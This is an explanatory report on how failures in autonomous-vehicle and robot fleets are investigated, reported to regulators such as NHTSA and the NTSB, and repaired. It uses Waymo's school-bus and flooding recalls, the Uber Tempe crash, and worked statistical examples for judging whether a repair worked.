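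Experiments can settle some of these disagreements, as they do for robots. *AgenTracer* gets some of its training labels by replaying failed runs with altered steps. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, an AI judge could run code and tests while investigating why software agents had failed. The best version's agreement with people was 0.83 on a similar scale, close to the 0.93 between people. Not every model benefited from being able to run code.

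Automated attribution is cheap enough to use on every failure. Guo and colleagues estimate that their system cost about $1.90 for all 1,228 runs they tested. An operator could run such a system on hundreds of failures and look for the component it identifies most often. If its errors are scattered across components, the true cause should stand out. But if it tends to wrongly pick the last step, analyzing more failures will repeat the same error, so the operator still needs to replay some runs with the suspected step corrected.

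These scores come from software agents. A robot's failure may also depend on physical conditions that don't appear in any message, such as a wet road or a worn gripper. *CockpitHAT* (2026), a paper on AI agents in vehicle cockpits, warns that systems trained only on text miss failures that depend on the vehicle's physical state.

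## Official investigations and what they publish

Engineers who look for a faulty component often work for the company that built it or under contract to it, as Cruise's outside investigators did. Government investigators can demand the company's records, and they usually publish at least part of what they learn. What they look for depends on whether their job is to find a defect the manufacturer must repair, explain an accident, or decide who broke the law.

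### Who investigates

NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, looks for defects and can demand documents, fine companies and order recalls. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigated the Orlando drone accident, determines an accident's probable cause and recommends changes. It has no regulatory power, so recipients may decline its recommendations. US law keeps its reports out of lawsuits for damages, which gives companies less reason to withhold information. Companies also take part in its investigations. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) names Waymo as a party to the board's school-bus inquiry. Party status gives the board access to people who understand the software, though their employer has a stake in the outcome.

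The NTSB is thorough and slow, and it investigates few cases of this kind. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expects the board's final report to take 12 to 24 months. In April 2026, the NTSB's *Automated Driving Systems Investigations* (2026) listed two completed investigations of vehicles under automated control, covering crashes in 2017 and 2018, and two open ones, both about Waymo.

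The Australian Transport Safety Bureau, which investigated the Melbourne drone show, covers aviation, shipping and rail, so a mass stoppage of robotaxis on an Australian road would fall outside its remit. It can compel people to answer questions but does not assign blame. In its reports, it separates the factors that contributed to an accident from others that only increased the risk. The bureau could therefore criticize the short distance to the spectators in its Melbourne report, although that distance did not cause the drones to fall.

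Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for inspectors with a similar role on the roads. They can enter premises, take evidence and demand information about incidents involving authorized self-driving vehicles. Their purpose is to reduce future harm, not to establish liability. In 2025 the government planned to implement the whole Act in the second half of 2027, so the inspectors have no track record yet.

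In China, the industry ministry approves vehicle models, the market regulator supervises recalls, the transport ministry oversees passenger services, and traffic police determine responsibility for crashes. After a robotaxi run by the company Hello struck two people in Zhuzhou in December 2025, police collected evidence from the company and commissioned technical tests of the car, according to the AI Incident Database's *Entity* page on Baidu. The database lists Baidu as a developer. If that is right, a fault in Baidu's software could affect more than one operator's fleet. As with the Wuhan stoppage, a police inquiry does not guarantee that the public will learn the cause.

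### From a complaint to a recall order

Most of NHTSA's work happens before any formal investigation. Its *Risk-Based Processes for Safety Defect Analysis and Management of Recalls* (2020) reports 75,267 consumer complaints and 966 recalls in 2019, but only 88 formal investigations. Manufacturers often recall vehicles after informal talks with the agency.

The agency usually gets much of its information from car owners, dealers and warranty claims. Waymo owns its robotaxis, so the agency learns little about them from those sources. Passengers and bystanders can complain, but they rarely know which software a car was running.

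Staff group incidents that seem to have a "common fault condition": a similar part, way of failing and conditions leading up to the failure. They then rate each group by how often the incidents occur, how badly they could hurt someone, and whether a driver or occupant would notice a warning. In the agency's sample chart, a hazard that could kill without warning gets the top rating at all but the lowest frequency. Nobody is aboard an empty robotaxi to notice a warning, which should raise the hazard's rating.

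A case that goes all the way passes through these stages:

1. In a *preliminary evaluation*, NHTSA asks the manufacturer for technical information and records of similar incidents.
2. In an *engineering analysis*, it may test parts, inspect vehicles and question other manufacturers.
3. If the evidence points to a safety defect and the company still hasn't acted, a panel of agency experts may review the case before NHTSA sends a letter requesting a recall.
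4. If the company refuses, NHTSA can make an initial decision that a defect exists, hold a public meeting, and then make a final decision and order the recall.
5. After a recall, NHTSA can open a *recall query* to find out whether it covered the right vehicles and whether the remedy worked, as it did in November 2026 for Waymo's school-bus software.

Few cases reach a formal order. Manufacturers must report a safety defect within five working days of when they knew or should have known about it, and they usually do so while NHTSA is still investigating.

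In May 2024 NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation and asked Waymo about seven collisions with barriers such as gates and chains. Waymo told the agency about nine more, according to its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), bringing the known total to 16. Nobody was hurt. Waymo had already been working on the problem, and it sent improved software to the fleet between November 7 and December 26, 2024. It didn't decide on a recall until May 1, 2025, when none of the 1,212 cars still had the old software.

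The last of the 16 collisions happened on December 11, in the middle of the update. Waymo did not disclose whether that car had the new version, so it is unclear whether the collision is evidence about the repair or another example of the original fault.

NHTSA's *Resources Related to Investigations and Recalls* gives target times of eight months for a preliminary evaluation or a recall query and 18 months for an engineering analysis. The earlier targets were 120 days for a preliminary investigation and less than a year for an engineering analysis, and the agency rarely met them. Motor1, a car news site, reports that government auditors sampled 35 investigations from 2018 to 2021 and found that 33 had run late.

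Even the slower targets fit poorly with how often robotaxi software changes. The school-bus fault was in releases that spanned 11 weeks. The software would change during an eight-month evaluation, so the agency depends on the company to keep the old version.

### What companies must report

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) has set the crash-reporting rules since June 16, 2025. The companies it names must report a crash on a public road if the automated driving system was on at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until it ended. They have five days to report a crash that killed somebody, sent somebody to a hospital, involved hitting a pedestrian or cyclist, set off an airbag or left a vehicle needing a tow. Less serious crashes go into a monthly report if the damage probably exceeds $1,000 or if, for example, the company's car was the only vehicle involved.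 Companies that report late or untruthfully can be fined up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

Companies used to have one day to report the worst crashes. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* explains that the agency often did not follow up for several days, and that companies usually called at once about notable crashes anyway. It also explains that the agency wanted a special order because its older early-warning rules require only quarterly reports, leave out many crashes and don't identify which vehicles have automated driving.

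The larger gap comes from the order's definition of a crash as a physical impact that causes, or allegedly causes, damage or injury. This includes a collision between other vehicles if the robotaxi contributed to it, so a pileup behind a stopped robotaxi would count. But if a robotaxi blocks an ambulance, enters a closed freeway lane or passes a school bus and nothing is hit, the incident does not have to appear in these reports. Most of the 1,593 stops in the San Francisco blackout did not have to appear either.

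NHTSA can still investigate such events if it hears about them some other way. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), which opened the school-bus evaluation, cites media reports as the prompt. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) describes a collision in Santa Monica that Waymo told the agency about on the day it happened. Waymo filed its required report five days later, and NHTSA opened an evaluation that same day. The crash rule worked as intended in that case. A shared fault is best caught before anybody is hit, but at that stage the agency relies on journalists, school officials and the company's candor to learn of it.

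Outsiders can download the crash reports, but they can't do much of the analysis described earlier. According to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, companies need not report how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles drive, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from the files alone. Companies may ask NHTSA to withhold the name of the software version, the written account of the crash, and whether the car was operating within the conditions it was designed for. An investigator of a shared fault would want the first two most. The public files also give only the month of each crash, so seven crashes in one evening would look the same as seven spread over four weeks.

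The order runs until April 2028. According to Mondaq's *The Road Ahead For Driverless Vehicles*, the US transport department promised in a September 2026 national strategy to continue crash-reporting oversight, defect investigations and recalls, but the strategy creates no binding duties.

### The death in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with a safety driver at the wheel.

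The sensors on Uber's automated Volvo detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, but never as a pedestrian, because its designers had not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time the classification changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict where she was going. It recognized the danger 1.2 seconds before the impact, then waited one second before braking, a delay Uber had added to prevent hard braking for false alarms. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking while the automated system was driving.

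The NTSB found several design faults that any Uber test car running that software would have had. It also examined the company. The issues it lists include Uber's testing procedures, its oversight of the safety driver, its safety culture, and state and federal policy. Uber had reduced the crew of each car from two people to one. The cars recorded their drivers on video, but managers rarely checked the recordings.

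In its 2019 report, the board found that the probable cause was the safety driver's failure to watch the road and the automated system because she was looking at her phone. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, weak oversight of its drivers, and lack of measures against the inattention that sets in when a machine does most of the driving as contributing factors, and attributed all three to a poor safety culture. The other contributing factors were the pedestrian's impairment and her crossing outside a crosswalk, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. Among other recommendations, the board asked NHTSA to require companies to submit safety assessments, which were then voluntary.

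The other inquiries into robots also look beyond the machine. In Melbourne, the Australian bureau examined pilots' training on new software, and in Orlando the NTSB criticized the lack of a second person to check the settings. In the school-bus case, the NTSB is looking at a remote assistant's wrong answer as well as the car's behavior. Staffing and training deserve this attention because all the robots in a fleet can share the same weaknesses in them, just as every car in Uber's test program depended on the same lax supervision.

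### One accident, analyzed two ways

A fault tree starts with the unwanted event and works backward to its possible causes. Engineers at Bell Laboratories invented the method in 1962 for the launch controls of a US missile. An OR gate means any one of the events below it is enough to cause the event above it, and an AND gate means all of them must happen.

Take an invented example. A hospital uses delivery robots, and the event to avoid is a robot blocking the emergency corridor for more than five minutes at night. This requires a robot to stop there AND nobody to move it in time. On any given night, the chances are as follows:

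- A robot stops in the corridor because its software misreads the shiny floor: 0.02.
- A robot stops there because a motor jams: 0.001.
- The wireless network fails, which stops a robot there and also prevents the remote helper from moving it: 0.005.
- The remote helper is too busy to respond in time: 0.1.

An analyst might work out the chance of a stop (about 0.026) and the chance that no help comes (about 0.105), and multiply them. The result is 0.0027, or one blockage in about 370 nights. This is wrong because the network failure appears on both sides of the AND gate. It is enough to block the corridor by itself, while the other two kinds of stop also need a busy helper. The correct chance is

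0.005 + 0.995 × 0.021 × 0.1 ≈ 0.0071,

or one night in about 141. Overlooking a shared cause made the corridor seem 2.6 times safer than it was.

Suppose the network goes down for nine minutes, three robots stop in the corridor, and a patient's bed can't get past. Based on the tree, the remedy is a second network. If the two networks fail independently, the chance of a blockage falls to 0.0021, or about one night in 470.

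CAST, short for Causal Analysis based on System Theory, is a method that Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed for investigating accidents. It treats an accident as a failure to keep a hazard under control. Investigators first collect the facts and identify the hazard. They then draw the control structure, which is all the people, organizations and devices that are supposed to contain the hazard, with the instructions and information that pass between them. For each one, they ask what it did and why that made sense at the time. They look for weaknesses that affect the whole structure, such as poor communication, and finally recommend changes. For the hospital, the main part of the analysis might look like this:

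| Part of the structure | What happened | Why it made sense at the time | Possible change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots | Stopped where they lost the network | The supplier had designed them for wide warehouse aisles | Let them continue to the next marked bay |
| Network technicians | Restarted equipment at 2 am without warning | Few people were online, and nobody had told them about the robots | Announce planned work to the robot team |
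| Nurses | Left the robots where they were | Their training had told them never to push one | Teach them to release the brakes and push |
| Managers | Had no porter near the corridor at night | The remote helper had always cleared stopped robots before | Put somebody on site in charge of clearing the corridor |

The nurses do not appear in the fault tree because the analyst who drew it never thought of them as a way to clear the corridor. Once CAST has identified them, the analyst can use the tree to estimate how much they would help. If trained nurses cleared nine blockages out of ten, whatever the cause, the chance would fall from 0.0071 to 0.0007, or one night in about 1,400. That is a bigger improvement than the second network would bring, and it would probably cost less.

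A fault tree gives a precise number even when it lacks an important branch or its probabilities are guesses. CAST produces no numbers, so it doesn't rank its recommendations, even when the list is long. It also needs candid interviews with technicians, nurses and managers, which an outsider may not get.

### Whether to look for a root cause

Many companies close an investigation by naming a root cause. Leveson objects that accidents usually need several conditions at once, and that calling one of them the root is a choice. The hospital could pick the network restart, the robots' stopping rule or the nurses' training with equal justification. The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen observed that investigators tend to stop when they reach a familiar explanation with a known fix. A software company will therefore tend to find software bugs. John Carroll, who studied investigations at nuclear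 plants, called the appeal of a single cause "root cause seduction", because it lets people hope that one repair will end the trouble.

The board's report on the Tempe crash describes failures throughout Uber's test program, but its probable cause begins with the safety driver. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable. They later charged the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The board did not decide who would face charges, and the driver was distracted. Still, someone who read only the first sentence of the finding would not learn about the design faults or the missing supervision, which put other people at risk from Uber's other cars.

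Defenders of root cause analysis reply that good practitioners already list several causes, and that the singular "cause" is just a habit of speech. They also argue that an operator with 4,000 cars on the road needs to know immediately which component to change, and that NHTSA can require a recall without establishing why managers approved a release. They add that a report that blames everything from the perception software to the company's culture may let everyone assume that someone else will act.

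The practical argument for focusing on the faulty component is strong in the first days after a fault appears in a fleet. Replacing the component protects every machine that shares it, and waiting for a full account of the organization would leave them all exposed. The argument is weak after that, because an investigation that ends with the component leaves in place the process that let the fault through. If the same hurried review approves the next release, the next fault will also reach the whole fleet.

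### The empty field in Waymo's recall reports

NHTSA's recall form has a field headed "Description of the cause". In four reports that Waymo filed between May 2025 and July 2026, this field is blank or marked "not reported". Two of the reports explain at least part of the mechanism elsewhere.

| Report | Subject | Explanation elsewhere in the report |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Gates and chains | The problem was in how the software detected the barrier or how it responded |
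| December 2025 | School buses | A new way of predicting other vehicles' behavior set off an older rule about not blocking them |
| May 2026 | Flooded roads | None, beyond the fact that cars could slow down without stopping |
| July 2026 | Freeway construction zones | The software gave other hazards too much priority, failed to recognize the zone, or both |

The blank field alone is therefore poor evidence of secrecy. Of the four reports, only the school-bus report is specific enough for another company to check its own software for the same conflict. None explains why Waymo's testing missed the fault before release.

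According to NHTSA's guide for the public, a recall report must include how and when the company found the defect, which vehicles are affected, the danger and the planned remedy. The guide does not list the cause. The agency does follow up on some omissions. After the flood recall, it told Waymo to file an amended report describing the remedy, which the company was still developing.

Even a complete form contains only what the manufacturer chose to report. Cruise's first written reports to NHTSA, for example, left out the fact that its car had dragged a pedestrian. The Safety Board's reports are much better evidence because its staff examine the records themselves, but those reports cover only a few cases.

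### What incident databases count

Several public databases collect incidents from many sources, mostly the press. They help with finding cases but are nearly useless for counting failures, because a single entry can cover one vehicle or many. The AI Incident Database has one entry, based on three reports, for the Wuhan stoppage, which reportedly affected 100 or more cars. It also has one entry for an earlier collision between a single Baidu robotaxi and a pedestrian, who suffered a minor injury.

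The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that uses AI to summarize and classify news. Its page on the Wuhan failure, *Baidu Robotaxi System Failure Strands Passengers in Wuhan*, lists "recognition/object detection" among the system's tasks. Robotaxis do perform this task, but neither of the published explanations, a lost connection and a command from engineers, involves a failure to recognize anything, so sorting failures by this label would misclassify the Wuhan incident.

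The Machine Record, a newer register, covers only commercial robots. *NHTSA opened a recall query into whether Waymo's software fix stopped its robotaxis from passing school buses*, one of its cases, gives the date of the incident as November 6, 2026, which is the day NHTSA opened the query. The entry adds to the number of cases even though it reports nothing noteworthy that a robot did. The register links every claim to its sources and saves copies of them, which is good practice, but the saved copy of one article on this case has the web address of an article about phone chargers.

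| Source | What makes one entry | Who reports | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| NHTSA crash data | A company's report of a crash | The companies named in the order | Events without a crash, mileage, exact dates |
| AI Incident Database | An event, however many machines it involves | Press reports | Events that no journalist covered |
| OECD monitor | An event in the news | News articles, classified by AI | Checked causes |
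| The Machine Record | An incident or an official action | Press reports and official documents | A consistent unit for counting |

Faults in factory and warehouse robots are harder to trace. US employers must report a worker's death within eight hours, and an amputation, the loss of an eye or a hospital admission within 24 hours. The same rules apply whatever machine was involved, so researchers have to search the written descriptions for the word "robot". Larry Layne, of the US institute for workplace safety research, found 41 robot-related deaths between 1992 and 2017 this way. The number is a minimum, since a description may not mention the robot. The records also omit near misses and software versions.

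Armed forces mostly investigate their own accidents. The US Air Force publishes accident reports on some of the expensive drones it has lost, but keeps its parallel safety investigations confidential. Losing a cheap drone usually costs too little to trigger a full inquiry, even though armies use far more of these drones and they are more likely to fail in groups.

A faulty release that stopped 500 warehouse robots for a day but injured nobody would not have to appear in the crash data or the injury reports. The public would hear of it only if the company announced it, customers complained about late parcels, or something caught fire, as happened at Ocado's warehouse in Erith.

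## Repairing the fleet and checking that the repair worked

Waymo's trouble with school buses is the best public record of a fleet repair that may have fallen short. The company corrected the software in every affected car by November 17, 2025. A year later NHTSA took up the case again, because most of the incidents it knew of had happened after that date.

### How the cars came to drive past school buses

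Drivers in Texas and Georgia have to stop for a school bus that is letting children on or off. The bus flashes red lights and swings out a stop sign.

Waymo's software had long included a feature that keeps its cars from blocking priority vehicles, such as city buses and school buses. The release of August 20, 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. The older feature then made the car drive on while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. Waymo says this happened only when the new predictions and the older feature were combined, so testing the predictions alone for accuracy could have missed the problem.

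| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-September 2025 | The August 20 release reaches most of the fleet |
| September 22 | A car slows to 5 mph for a school bus and drives on, the first event that Waymo later traces to the fault |
| October | Engineers studying a rise in such events find the cause |
| October 17 | NHTSA opens a preliminary evaluation |
| October 30 | A Waymo safety committee decides to send out a hotfix, a correction outside the regular release schedule |
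| November 5 to 17 | Waymo installs the hotfix in stages |
| December 2 | Waymo's safety board decides on a recall |
| December 10 | Waymo files recall 25E084, which covers 3,067 vehicles |
| January 12, 2026 | A remote assistant gives a car in Austin a wrong answer, and it passes a school bus |
| March 25 | Another Waymo car passes a school bus in Austin |
| November 6 | NHTSA opens a recall query |

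Waymo's own monitoring detected the September 22 event, which did not lead to a traffic citation. According to NHTSA, on the same day a Waymo car in Atlanta came out of a side street, stopped beside a school bus, and then drove around the front of it, close to children who were getting off. Waymo's report doesn't give a city, so the two accounts may describe the same event. The company knows of 12 citations connected with the fault, all between September 25 and November 14. It knows of no collisions connected with the fault.

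The first car received the correction 44 days after the first known event, and the last car received it 12 days later. The recall report mentions no restriction on driving near school buses in the meantime.

### Further passings in Austin

Austin's school district has cameras on all 519 of its buses, so it has an unusually full record. Its letter to Waymo, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), reports that Waymo cars had illegally passed its buses 19 times since the start of the school year, about 1.5 times a week. In one case, the car drove past the bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. Five of the 19 cases came after November 5, when Waymo wrote to the district that software updates were in place. The district concluded that the updates were not working and demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the roads from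 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m.

A district police official says in FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times* that Waymo disagreed with the district's assessment of the risk and declined to pause. Four days after the letter, the head of NHTSA's defects office emailed Waymo to ask whether it would pause as requested, whether it had a fix, and whether it planned a recall (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*).

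The five passings are weak evidence against the repair, because November 5 was only the first day of the rollout. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* dates all 19 passings to November 14 or earlier, and some cars still had the old software until November 17. Waymo knows which version each of the five cars was running but has not told the public. An operator that announces a repair should say when the last machine will have it, so that people don't blame the new software for failures of the old.

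The illegal school bus passes that followed are harder to explain. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* puts Austin's count at 24 by mid-January, while Education Week (2026) gives 23. In early December, the school district lent Waymo a parking lot and seven buses from different makers, and Waymo tested two cars there for four hours. Kris Hafezizadeh, the district's transportation head, said two or three more violations followed the test. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026) reports a pass on March 25, when children were boarding.

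No change to the predictions would have prevented the failure on January 12. At about 7:55 am, an empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for an oncoming school bus on an undivided street. The car then sent a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. NTSB investigators counted six vehicles that passed the bus during that stop. Four human drivers went by before the Waymo car moved, and another followed it.

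Human drivers also pass stopped school buses illegally. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports Waymo's claim that the November update had made its cars better than human drivers in these situations. Koopman roughly estimated that they were perhaps ten times worse. Austin's cameras catch a little over 7,000 illegal passings a year by all drivers, or about 3,500 in half a school year, so Waymo's 24 by mid-January were about 0.7 percent of the total. Waymo is right if its cars made up more than 0.7 percent of the vehicles that met a stopped bus, and Koopman is right if they made up 0.07 percent. Neither Waymo nor the district has published that share.

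To judge the repair, investigators have to compare how the same cars drove before and after it. Comparing the cars with human drivers matters for deciding whether they should be driving near schools at all, but it is little help in checking whether the repair worked.

### Why most of the incidents could come after the repair

The recall query covers 2,895 vehicles. NHTSA says that most of the incidents reported during its first evaluation occurred after November 17, 2025. It has not found that the repair failed, but it wants to find out whether the repair was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" around school buses and had received no citations since March, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

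NHTSA is keeping the number of incidents confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), a blog post on the opening document. The Austin and Atlanta districts together recorded 25 passings before the repair was complete, and news reports describe far fewer after it. Since most of the incidents NHTSA counted came after November 17, the agency must know of many that have not been in the news.

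The repair may have been incomplete, so that the software still sometimes moves a car to get it out of the bus's way. No public evidence clearly supports or contradicts this. Waymo could check by replaying the later incidents to see whether the software had classified the car as blocking somebody.

There is better evidence for a second cause, or several. The January case is one, since the wrong answer came from a person. Others seem to be older than the August release:

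- Waymo's engineers found the fault while studying "increased rates" of passing school buses, which suggests that the cars had sometimes done it before.
- Atlanta's schools counted six passings since May 2025, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025). Any that happened in May cannot have come from software dated August 20.
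- Waymo connected only 12 citations with the fault. Even if all 12 were from Austin, that leaves seven of the 19 passings there. Some of the seven may not have led to a citation, but the others would need a different explanation.
- Hafezizadeh said that some of the cars did not stop for the bus at all. The recall describes cars that had stopped or were stopping and then moved off too early.

If so, the hotfix may have worked as Waymo designed it to and still failed to prevent many of the passings. Koopman asked in early 2026 whether the behavior was old or new, and said that Waymo must already know.

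The remaining possibility is that the cars improved but there were more occasions to fail, and more people counting. The August release was in wide use for about nine school weeks before the hotfix was complete. Some 36 school weeks then passed before NHTSA opened the query, and Waymo's fleet was growing. Here is how that could work, with invented numbers:

| | Before the repair | After the repair |
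|---|---|---|
| School weeks | 9 | 36 |
| Stopped buses met per week | 4,000 | 6,000 |
| Total encounters | 36,000 | 216,000 |
| Buses passed | 36 | 54 |
| Rate | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 4,000 |

In this example 60 percent of the incidents come after the repair, although the repair has cut the failure rate by three-quarters.

NHTSA also counts more kinds of behavior than the recall covers. In its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), the agency asked about every allegation that a car had passed a bus that was about to load passengers, loading them or finishing, whatever the car had done before. A company legally required to report all of these will probably disclose incidents that no camera or bystander had noticed. The same letter asked Waymo how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus. An outsider would need those counts to calculate the rates in the table, but neither NHTSA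 nor Waymo has published them.

### How many clean encounters it takes

Before releasing a repair to the fleet, engineers can replay the recorded failures through the old and new software. A pass by the new version counts only if the old version fails on the same recording. They can then vary the scene in simulation by placing the bus ahead, across the junction or in the oncoming lane, and by changing the traffic behind the car. Waymo's recall report says the hotfix went out after "successful validation" but does not describe the tests.

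Such tests cover the situations that somebody thought of. Whether the repair works on the street is a matter of counting. Suppose the repaired cars meet n stopped buses and pass none of them. If their true failure rate is p, and each encounter is independent of the others, the chance of such a clean run is

(1 − p)^n.

The 95 percent upper limit is the rate at which a clean run would have only a 5 percent chance of happening, so

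(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, and so

p ≈ 3 ÷ n.

Take the invented fleet again, with an old failure rate of 1 in 1,000 and 6,000 stopped buses a week.

| Encounters without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate | Compared with the old rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 in 100 | 30 times as high |
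| 3,000 (half a week) | 1 in 1,000 | The same |
| 6,000 (one week) | 1 in 2,000 | Half |
| 30,000 (five weeks) | 1 in 10,000 | A tenth |

The operator needs 3,000 clean encounters before it can even say that the cars are probably no worse than they were before, so a session in a parking lot can't confirm a repair of this kind. If Waymo's two cars made 100 approaches to Austin's buses in their four hours (the real number is not public), the unrepaired software would have had a 90 percent chance of making no mistakes. The session could still have been useful for collecting data on different light patterns and conditions, which is how Waymo described it, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*.

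A single failure doesn't prove that the repair was bad. If the repair has cut the true failure rate to 1 in 20,000, the chance of at least one failure in 30,000 encounters is still 1 − e^(−1.5), or 78 percent. The upper limit on the failure rate is about 4.7 ÷ n after one failure in n encounters, and about 6.3 ÷ n after two. One failure in 30,000 encounters therefore gives a limit of about 1 in 6,300, which is still far below the old rate.

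The operator should therefore decide in advance what failure rate it will accept and how many encounters it will count. A team that restarts the count after every failure, because each one seemed to have a special explanation, will eventually get a run with no failures. Even at the old rate of 1 in 1,000, about one in 20 runs of 3,000 encounters has no failures.

The rule also works only if somebody would notice every failure, the software stays the same throughout, and the encounters resemble the ones that caused the trouble. For example, a thousand encounters with buses on empty streets are weak evidence that a repair has fixed a fault that appears when a car's software determines that the car is blocking the way.

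The same calculation works for Waymo's statement about citations, with weeks in place of encounters. Austin had about 20 school weeks between March 25 and November 6, 2026. If there were no citations in that time, the 95 percent upper limit is 3 ÷ 20, or 0.15 a week, a tenth of the 1.5 a week that the district recorded in the fall of 2025. This is good evidence that the cars now behave much better in Austin, if they still meet about as many buses there and the district still sends a citation for each passing. It is weaker evidence about other cities. Koopman notes that reports in Atlanta depended on people seeing the violations as they happened.

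It is also weak evidence about the hotfix, because Waymo has changed the software since. The weeks just after November 17 are more informative. Austin's count rose by five in the roughly six school weeks between the district's November letter and mid-January, or about 0.8 a week. That is about half the fall rate, but with so few events the 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 0.2 to 1.5. The hotfix may have prevented most of the passings or none of them. NHTSA could reasonably conclude that the November 2025 remedy was inadequate and that the cars have since been fixed.

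### Did every machine get the repair?

A repair can also fail because it missed some of the machines. NHTSA opened another recall query on October 30, 2026, about loose hardware in the battery packs of trucks and buses. Several manufacturers had kept finding more packs with the problem. The engine maker Cummins amended its recall four times in five months, and its count rose from 19 to 107.

Software makes this easier. Waymo records the version on each car, so it could look up which cars had the August release. An operator still has to watch for machines that were switched off or in a workshop during the update, spare computers, and new vehicles that leave the factory with an older release, because any of these can bring the fault back into the fleet.

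### Keeping the machines out of trouble until the repair is ready

A company can usually restrict its cars within hours, while a tested software repair takes weeks or months. The May 2026 flooding recall, number 26E026, shows how reliable a restriction is.

On April 20 an empty Waymo car in San Antonio reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected water that might be too deep, slowed down and drove in. The water swept it into a creek, according to a Bloomberg story in Claims Journal (2026). That day Waymo used weather controls and changes to the cars' maps to restrict driving on fast roads prone to flooding. The recall, filed on May 6, covers 3,791 vehicles and lists these restrictions as an interim remedy.

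The interim remedy failed after a month. On May 20, more than two inches of rain fell on Atlanta during the afternoon rush hour, and an empty Waymo car got stuck on a flooded street. Associated Press' *Waymo pauses driverless car service in Atlanta and Texas* (2026) confirms the stranding and adds that the storm delayed at least one other Waymo vehicle. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) reports that Waymo later said one car had needed recovery and "a handful" had been delayed.

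The restrictions failed because they depended on a warning. FOX 5 Atlanta's *Waymo suspends Atlanta service after sudden downpour traps driverless car* reports that the street flooded before the National Weather Service had issued an alert and before Waymo's own internal triggers took effect. The cars were still on the road with the same software that had driven a car into the water in San Antonio. It is less certain that the software made the same mistake again, because the reports differ. Bloomberg reports that the car drove into the flood and got stuck, while FOX 5 Atlanta says it encountered the flood and came to a complete stop.

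One passenger told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) that her Waymo first got stuck that day when it tried to pull over for safety into a church parking lot that was also flooded. A restriction tied to weather reports would not help with a flood that had another cause, such as a broken water main. The newspaper asked Waymo how a car would respond to such a flood and got no answer.

After the storm, Waymo took the blunter measure of suspending service. It shut down in Atlanta for about a week and paused in Texas cities ahead of forecast storms. San Antonio had already been without service since late April. In November 2026, Waymo took an even blunter measure and halted all freeway driving in the US.

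| Interim measure | What has to go right | What the company gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid flood-prone fast roads in bad weather | The warning comes before the water, and the map marks the right roads | Some trips on some days |
| Pause a city when storms are forecast | The forecast is right | All trips in that city, possibly for days |
| Stay off freeways altogether | The cars know which roads are freeways | All freeway trips until the repair is ready |
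| Stay off the roads in school-bus hours, as Austin asked | The clock is right | About eight hours of service each school day |

The freeway ban and the school-hours pause are the most restrictive measures, but also the most dependable, because nobody has to predict where or when the danger will appear. The only equally simple rule for flooding would be to stop whenever it might rain hard. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that cars need 20 minutes to get off the exposed roads, and that in ten storms the alert comes 30 minutes before the flooding six times, 10 minutes before it twice, and after the flooding starts twice. The restriction then works in only six storms. Acting on an earlier and less certain sign, such as heavy rain on the radar, would get cars off the roads in time in more storms, but would also remove them on many days when nothing floods.

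Koopman points out that Waymo had options in Austin short of a full pause. It could have put safety drivers in the cars during school hours, or used online bus-tracking services to route the cars around school buses. As far as he knew, it did neither.

### Checking that the repair has not added a fault

An update that changed the cars' predictions introduced the school-bus fault, and another update repaired it by reversing a priority. A car now stays stopped for a school bus with its lights flashing, even if it believes it is blocking another vehicle. This protects children, but the old feature also had a purpose, and a Waymo car that will not move could delay an ambulance behind it on a narrow street. No such incident has been reported, and Waymo may have allowed for this case. Testers should still check it, because the repair changed how the car decides whether to stay or move.

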